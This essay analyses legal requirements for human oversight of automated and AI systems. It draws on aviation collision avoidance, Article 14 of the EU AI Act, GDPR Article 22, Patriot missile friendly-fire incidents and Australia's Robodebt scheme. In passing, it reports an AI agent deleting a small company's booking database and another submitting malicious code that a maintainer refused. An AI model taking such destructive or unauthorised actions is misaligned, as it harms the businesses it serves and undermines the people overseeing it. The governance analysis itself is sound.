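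Even a perfect test would determine only which models may be released. The model that deleted PocketOS's database could have passed in all four areas, because they cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not the deletion of a small company's bookings. Both aircraft at Überlingen had valid airworthiness certificates, but certification did not settle which order to obey in the last 43 seconds. Approval before release can keep exceptionally dangerous models off the market, and it may be the most important control for dangers such as biological weapons. But it leaves permissions, spending caps and automatic stops to the organisations that use the models.

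A released AI model is harder to withdraw than an aircraft is to ground. Regulators were able to ground the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide within days of its second crash because every aircraft had a registered owner. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aircraft obey physical laws that don't change, so engineers could refine TCAS using millions of simulated encounters and expect the results to hold a decade later. AI agents work among people who adapt to them, including criminals looking for a message that will make an agent misbehave. Regulation can't make those conditions as stable as the physics of flight, so passing a test may be little evidence that an agent will withstand an attack invented a few months later.

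TCAS also has a narrow task. It chooses among a few ways of climbing, descending or holding a vertical speed, in one kind of emergency, and every manufacturer builds it to the same standard. A general-purpose agent may both write code and negotiate with suppliers. But an organisation can give its agent a narrow task, as the shop did with refunds, and then rate the possible failures by severity. Different companies could also give their agents the same fixed rules for settling conflicts, like the TCAS rule that uses identification numbers to decide which aircraft reverses.

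Aircraft designs change slowly. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. AI developers release new models every few months, so if certification took several years, models would be obsolete by the time they were approved. Slow design change doesn't guarantee safety, though. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left its rating unchanged. A small change to an approved design can deserve as much scrutiny as a new design.

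People in aviation have strong shared reasons to prevent crashes. Pilots are on board, and one airline's crash can frighten away another's customers. An AI company, by contrast, may lose little when its customer's agent harms a third party. But shared interest alone was not enough in aviation. The House committee named production pressures among the causes of the Boeing 737 MAX's flaws, and cooperation became normal only with laws, independent investigators and protection for people who report mistakes. AI companies could build much of this too, but they would have to do so while racing one another.

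Aviation took nearly four decades to develop automatic collision avoidance and make it compulsory. The airline industry began work on it in 1955. The following year two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged tests but would have raised too many false alarms near busy airports. A collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and in 1981 the FAA decided to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Another collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, after which Congress made TCAS compulsory for larger airliners. The final deadline was the end of 1993.

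AI developers can copy one part of this history on their own. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the display hidden from the pilots. Observers recorded each alert and judged whether it made sense. Pilots could not see the display and act on it until a second trial in 1987. A company could similarly test an automatic stop for its AI agents by running it for a month without letting it stop anything. If it would have interrupted 400 harmless tasks and missed two of the five harmful ones, the company would find out before letting it interrupt any real work.

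## Whether the law should require a human to supervise in real time

Lawmakers worried about fast AI systems often require a person to oversee them. The best-known such requirement, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, calls for less live supervision than people tend to assume.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says the provider must enable the overseer to:

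- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

The stop procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This is simple for a program that sorts job applications, because it can stop sending rejections while staff take over the remaining applications. A ventilator that just stopped would suffocate the patient, so its designers need to provide a fallback as well as a stop button.

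This list does not require anyone to watch every action. The overseer needs these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate" to the system. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads the article as requiring the power to override, not a person's presence. He runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the text supports his reading. Only one clause requires approval before the deployer acts. If a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

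Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. In their view, Article 14 requires a working switch and a person able to use it. That person can use it in real time, after reading the logs, or beforehand by setting limits. For example, a person can't correct an emergency brake in the moment but can adjust the distance at which it triggers.

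It is unclear how far limits set in advance will satisfy a law about overseeing systems "during the period in which they are in use". A provider whose system acts too fast for live correction will have to argue that such limits are enough, or make the system's output reversible. The European standard that should help is the same late draft that covers logging. *AI Agents Under EU Law* found no official guidance on agents by early 2026.

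The Act also leaves a gap between the company that designs the oversight (the provider) and the one that carries it out (the deployer). Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige deployers to adopt them. Deployers must assign competent people with enough authority, follow the instructions and monitor the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) similarly finds that only providers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, although employers control many of its causes. For example, a provider can't stop an employer from giving a clerk 60 files an hour, even if it puts a warning on the screen.

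*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs power over the system, adequate information, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals mostly with power and information. An overseer who has both may still approve everything because they are tired and want to go home.

### Europe's privacy law and a Californian rule

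Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

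California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that apply to automated decisions from January 2027. They are unusually clear about what counts as human involvement.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | California's privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | Significant decisions about a person made solely by machine | Significant decisions, such as on loans, housing and jobs, made without human involvement |
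| What the human must be able to do | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Consider the person's case and change the decision | Interpret the output, weigh it with other information and change the decision |
| When the human acts | While the system is in use | Before the decision, or afterwards on request | Before the decision, or afterwards on appeal |

None of these rules requires someone to watch a machine continuously. A California bill, SB 833, came closer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes it as a proposal for real-time monitoring and human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure. Read literally, the proposal would rule out an AI system that isolates a faulty power line, because such a system has to act within a fraction of a second.

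European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a token gesture doesn't count as human review and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* is therefore too harsh in saying that the GDPR comes with no guidance on the quality of human review. But the 2018 guidance sets no minimum time per case and no required rate of caught errors, and a regulator would need these to prove that a review was a sham.

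### Reasons to require a person

Supporters of mandatory supervision rely on four claims, and each one justifies a somewhat different role for the human.

**People notice situations that no one wrote a rule for.** On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. No one had programmed that inference into the system. The maintainer who refused an AI agent's malicious code in July 2026 is a more modest example.

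Critics can reply that these are the cases people remember, and nobody keeps a list of officers who overrode a correct warning. Both men also had minutes or longer to think, and they had information from sources other than the machine. The claim is true, but it supports giving people time and independent evidence. It doesn't show that someone watching a fast system would notice much.

**Someone must answer for the decision.** Regulators normally hold people responsible for what they control. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI breaks this link. They cite a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that warns regulators may be unable to tell who was responsible. Having a human approve each decision seems to restore the link.

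Philosophers debating autonomous weapons have developed a less demanding standard called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu trace its two conditions to a theory of moral responsibility. The system must respond to the reasons that people would consider relevant, and somebody must have accepted its behaviour as their own. Neither condition requires constant supervision. In Britain, for example, a named company can answer for a driverless car even though no one is watching the road. Supporters of live approval might plausibly argue that a distant executive feels less responsible than someone who signs off in real time, but the executive can change the system, which the person signing off usually cannot do.

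**Institutions owe people a human judgement.** A rejected applicant may have circumstances that the form didn't cover. HIIG's *Human in the Loop?*, a project page from a Berlin research institute, notes that machine decisions often fail to fit individual situations for this reason. In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a law professor there, argues that people are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy but can give those affected a hearing. This argument would hold even if the machine became more accurate than any official, because being heard matters to people regardless of the result.

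In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto suspect that EU law favours human decision-makers because their flaws are familiar, and that this can protect bad human practices from better automated ones. Human judgement can also be unfair, as when a prejudiced clerk turns down an applicant. Still, a right to be heard is a right to put one's case, and an official can listen after the machine has made a provisional decision. The hearing is most valuable before the decision takes effect, because a tenant who wins an appeal after an eviction has already lost the home.

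**Requiring human supervision slows a system to a pace people can govern.** If an official must approve every demand for repayment, a faulty program harms dozens of people a day instead of thousands, and complaints arrive while the damage is still small. But this works only if the official takes time over each case, as Cigna's doctors reportedly didn't. A cap on the number of decisions a day slows the system more reliably because it doesn't depend on the official's attention.

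Pope Leo XIV has applied the second of these ideas, responsibility, to decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that such decisions must remain under human oversight. He also warned, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His position is stronger than a general preference for human involvement because it singles out decisions whose harm money can't repair. But oversight doesn't have to mean approving each act, which matters when an approaching missile may leave too little time for approval.

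### Reasons not to

The most practical objection is that supervisors can't do what the law requires of them. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required officials to have the final say, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could perform the oversight these policies relied on. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same objection to Article 14.

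Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a company that assigns an exhausted clerk has broken the rule as written, and one could blame the company rather than the rule. But an inspector can easily check that somebody was on duty and had attended a course, which, as Bauer notes, is weak evidence of whether that person could catch a mistake. Companies will naturally spend their effort on what inspectors can easily check.

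Green's other, more serious criticism is that a human in the loop can make a faulty system look acceptable, so the agency buys it and the vendor can say that the machine never made the final decision. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which the person is basically a rubber stamp. The law can encourage this by accident. Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023) lists regulatory arbitrage as one way the law encourages firms to add a human. A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions, for example, gives a firm a reason to hire someone to click "approve".

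European courts and regulators have begun to address nominal human oversight. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a clerk pass on the score. According to Bauer, a system also remains high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output. These are good rules, but they require someone to check what that person or clerk actually does.

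### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent an accident may still be the easiest person to punish. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

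Htin applies the idea to the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, while Uber settled with the victim's family. He calls the driver a "liability sponge", citing a 2019 article by the journalist Karen Hao. His other example is a social worker who uses a program to predict which children are in danger. She is blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides a low score and removes a child who was safe, or overrides a high score and the child is hurt. If she follows a biased score, she is blamed for enforcing the bias.

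Operators can be at fault even if Elish is right. Uber's driver was watching television, and a law that excused her completely would give the next driver less reason to pay attention. The problem arises when the law holds only her responsible. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish setups in which a person only monitors from those in which the person makes one decision at the end or works with the machine throughout. They want the law to treat these setups differently, so that people don't become scapegoats for failures outside their control. *Humans Outside the Loop*, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, goes further and proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it who make the design and business decisions.

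One workable rule would hold the operator responsible for breaking a clear duty that they had the time and means to fulfil, and hold the company responsible for everything else. Under that rule, Uber's driver would still be guilty of watching her phone, but Uber would also have had to justify a safety plan that depended on one person staying alert for hours.

### When waiting does the harm

Waiting for a human to approve an action can also harm people. An automated external defibrillator in a railway station, for example, analyses a patient's heart rhythm and decides whether a shock would help. A bystander usually presses the button when told to. Without treatment, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by about 7% to 10% a minute. If the law required a doctor to approve each shock and that took three minutes, between a fifth and a quarter of the patients who would have lived might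 die.

No one proposes a law requiring a human to supervise a defibrillator in real time, because engineers have thoroughly tested its one decision, whether to deliver a shock, and regulators approve the device before sale. The defibrillator is a good counterexample to the claim that life-and-death decisions always need a human judge, but it is a poor precedent for a general-purpose AI agent, which nobody can test in the same way.

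Firms can also lose money while people deliberate. Knight Capital lost about $10 million for each minute its staff spent looking for the fault. Such losses are a reason not to require approval before an automatic stop, but they don't justify letting trading resume without approval. A person should rarely have to approve a stop that leaves things safe, but should often have to approve a restart.

### Test the supervision first

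Green proposes instead that institutions be required to justify an algorithm before they use it. A government agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden from the clerks expected to spot each error to the agency, which would have to show that they can.

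*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An experiment should measure the errors that reviewers introduce as well as those they catch. Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and w the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

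e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 5% wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of the 50 errors, which is 15. If they also overturn 2% of the 950 correct decisions, they add 19 new errors, so the agency would make fewer errors without them. Reviewers reduce the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than 1.6% of the correct decisions. That limit falls as the program becomes more accurate. If only 1% of its decisions were wrong and reviewers still corrected 30% of the errors, the limit would be 0.3%.

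This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a benefit is much worse than wrongly paying it, the agency could have reviewers look only at refusals. Because reviewers could then overturn refusals but not payments, even fairly careless ones might do some good.

Critics can object that Green's procedure is slow and expensive, and that a small council can't run experiments. Several councils could share an experiment, since they often buy the same software. A harder problem is that an agency may be a bad judge of its own case. Boeing and the FAA had elaborate procedures for testing their assumptions about pilots, but the assumptions were still wrong. Green's requirement of public review is meant to address this problem, so a reluctant agency would want to drop that requirement most.

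### Slowing the machine to human speed

If people can't keep up with a machine, the law could slow the machine down. Often this causes very little disruption. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives staff time to telephone the customer without delaying other payments. Railway's 48-hour grace period for deletions works on the same principle.

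Competition makes slowing down harder. A high-speed trading firm that waited 1.5 seconds for a person's approval would lose every race to rivals that didn't, so no firm can slow down alone, even if all of them would prefer a slower market. An exchange can solve this by slowing everybody equally. IEX, an American exchange, routes orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and makes it harder for the fastest firms to exploit out-of-date prices. So a shared delay is practical, but it would have to be thousands of times longer to let a person read an order, and traders could move to exchanges that had no delay. To prevent that, a rule would need to cover every exchange, preferably in every country.

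Physical limits sometimes leave no time for human review, whatever the law requires. A moving car 20 metres from a pedestrian, for example, may have to brake immediately. Designers can still make such emergencies less urgent, for instance by having the car drive more slowly near schools. An automated system that regularly has to make split-second decisions may be operating too fast for its surroundings.

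Slowing down does little good when nobody understands the system well enough to judge it. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, where even the engineers working on the software often don't understand what the changes will do.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

Missile defence is the hardest case for both sides. The decision involves life and the use of force, so in the Pope's view people must keep control of it, but they may have only seconds to make it.

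In the early hours of 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. A human was in the loop, since the battery's crew decided to fire, but Britain's board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters.

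Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. By then, commanders had told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it launched at once, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

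Supporters of requiring human approval can argue that White would probably have lived if the battery had needed a person's order to fire. Skeptics can reply that the Tornado's crew died even though a person had approved the shot. That approval added little protection, because almost everything the battery's crew knew came from the machine that had made the error.

The rarity of real threats also made their task harder. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions during the war, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each missile. The Army had designed Patriot and trained its crews for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly everything on the screen would be hostile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

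In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because of an error in its software clock, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. A law that required lengthy human deliberation before every interception could easily cause similar deaths by making defenses fire too late.

The British inquiry's findings suggest that setting tighter limits in advance would have been better than either lengthening the debate in the cabin or eliminating it. The inquiry found that the criteria for classifying something as a radar-seeking missile were too broad for the conditions in Iraq, and that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Officers could have narrowed the criteria in the months before the war. They could also have barred any battery without proper communications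 from firing at that class of target. The Defense Science Board, however, recommended more operator involvement, along with the changes to software, displays and training that would make it useful.

US policy allows this approach. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from that review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. In a supervised system, an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

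That definition restates the timing condition in military language and has the same weakness. An operator may be able to stop a battery before its second mistaken launch, but the first one killed the Tornado's crew. The exemption also removes a layer of review from the weapons most like the Patriot. Keeping the advance review for those weapons would be more sensible, because the live supervisor can do so little.

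### Where nobody needs the speed

A welfare agency does not face the time pressure of an approaching missile. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's government ran a scheme called Robodebt that compared the earnings people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Officials had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year and often checked with employers. The automated scheme raised the number to as many as 20,000 a week.

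The program spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost the job and then claimed benefits. The tax record would show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 as undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits and send a demand for repayment. Anyone who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

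Some of the supposed debts were years old, so the government would have lost almost nothing by waiting. If each case had taken an official two hours, 20,000 cases a week would have required about 1,100 staff. The government could have hired them or pursued fewer debts, but it chose to process cases quickly because it wanted the savings.

Robodebt is strong evidence for human review before a harmful decision takes effect, but also evidence against relying on senior approval. Ministers and senior officials approved the policy, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might be unlawful. Lower-ranking officials who saw the harm couldn't stop it. The scheme needed a reviewer outside the department with access to the legal advice, which is roughly what Green's public review would provide.

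Credit decisions are similar, with less at stake in each case. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and refuses 300. Reviewing every application for half an hour would take 500 hours a day, or more than 60 people. If one in ten rejected applicants asks for a person to reconsider, the reviews take 15 hours, and two people can do them. The applicants who ask think something is wrong and can explain what it is, which gives the reviewers information that the program lacked. But people who don't know they can appeal, or have given up on banks, won't be among the 30, so the lender should also review some randomly chosen refusals.

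### Which decisions to keep for people

Most of these arguments are compatible if the law specifies which decisions a human must make, rather than just requiring a human to be present. People are well suited to approving policies, handling exceptions and authorising irreversible acts. The table applies this approach to the examples above.

| Automated decision | Can it wait for a person? | What the person should decide |
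|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | No | Which triggers and limits to use, before the car goes on sale |
| Intercepting a missile | Seldom | When and where to allow automatic fire, and at what |
| Sending a share order | Not each order | The caps, and whether to restart after a stop |
| Sending a suspicious payment | Yes, for days | Whether this payment goes ahead |
| Refusing a loan | Yes | Any refusal that the applicant contests, plus a sample |
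| Cutting off a benefit | Yes | Each case, before the money stops |

People who approve a policy in advance also have to keep reviewing it. Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as a form of continuing human involvement only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish law firm's commentary published by In Principle, gives the example of a system that awards pay rises. An overseer checks that the overall pattern of rises stays within a set level of parity, rather than examining each one. This would catch a program that favours men but miss one that unfairly denied a rise to a single employee, so that employee also needs someone to appeal to.

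Handling exceptions works only if the right cases reach a person. The system can pass on cases that its designers didn't test for, and the people affected can raise others. Htin suggests that judges record their own judgement before they see a program's risk score, and reconcile the two if they differ. This is worth an extra quarter of an hour when a prison sentence is at stake, but it would be a waste of time for routine refunds.

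The rule that a person should authorise irreversible acts suits AI agents well, but it needs an exception for cases where waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In missile defence, for example, both intercepting and failing to intercept can kill people. A commander therefore has to authorise automatic fire in advance, and only for a particular battery, on a particular night, against missiles on particular paths. Automatic fire must be switched off again when the threat has passed. A law could require the commander's name on the order and an investigation after every launch. It should also require the system to be tested on recorded air traffic that includes many friendly aircraft before anyone may give the order.
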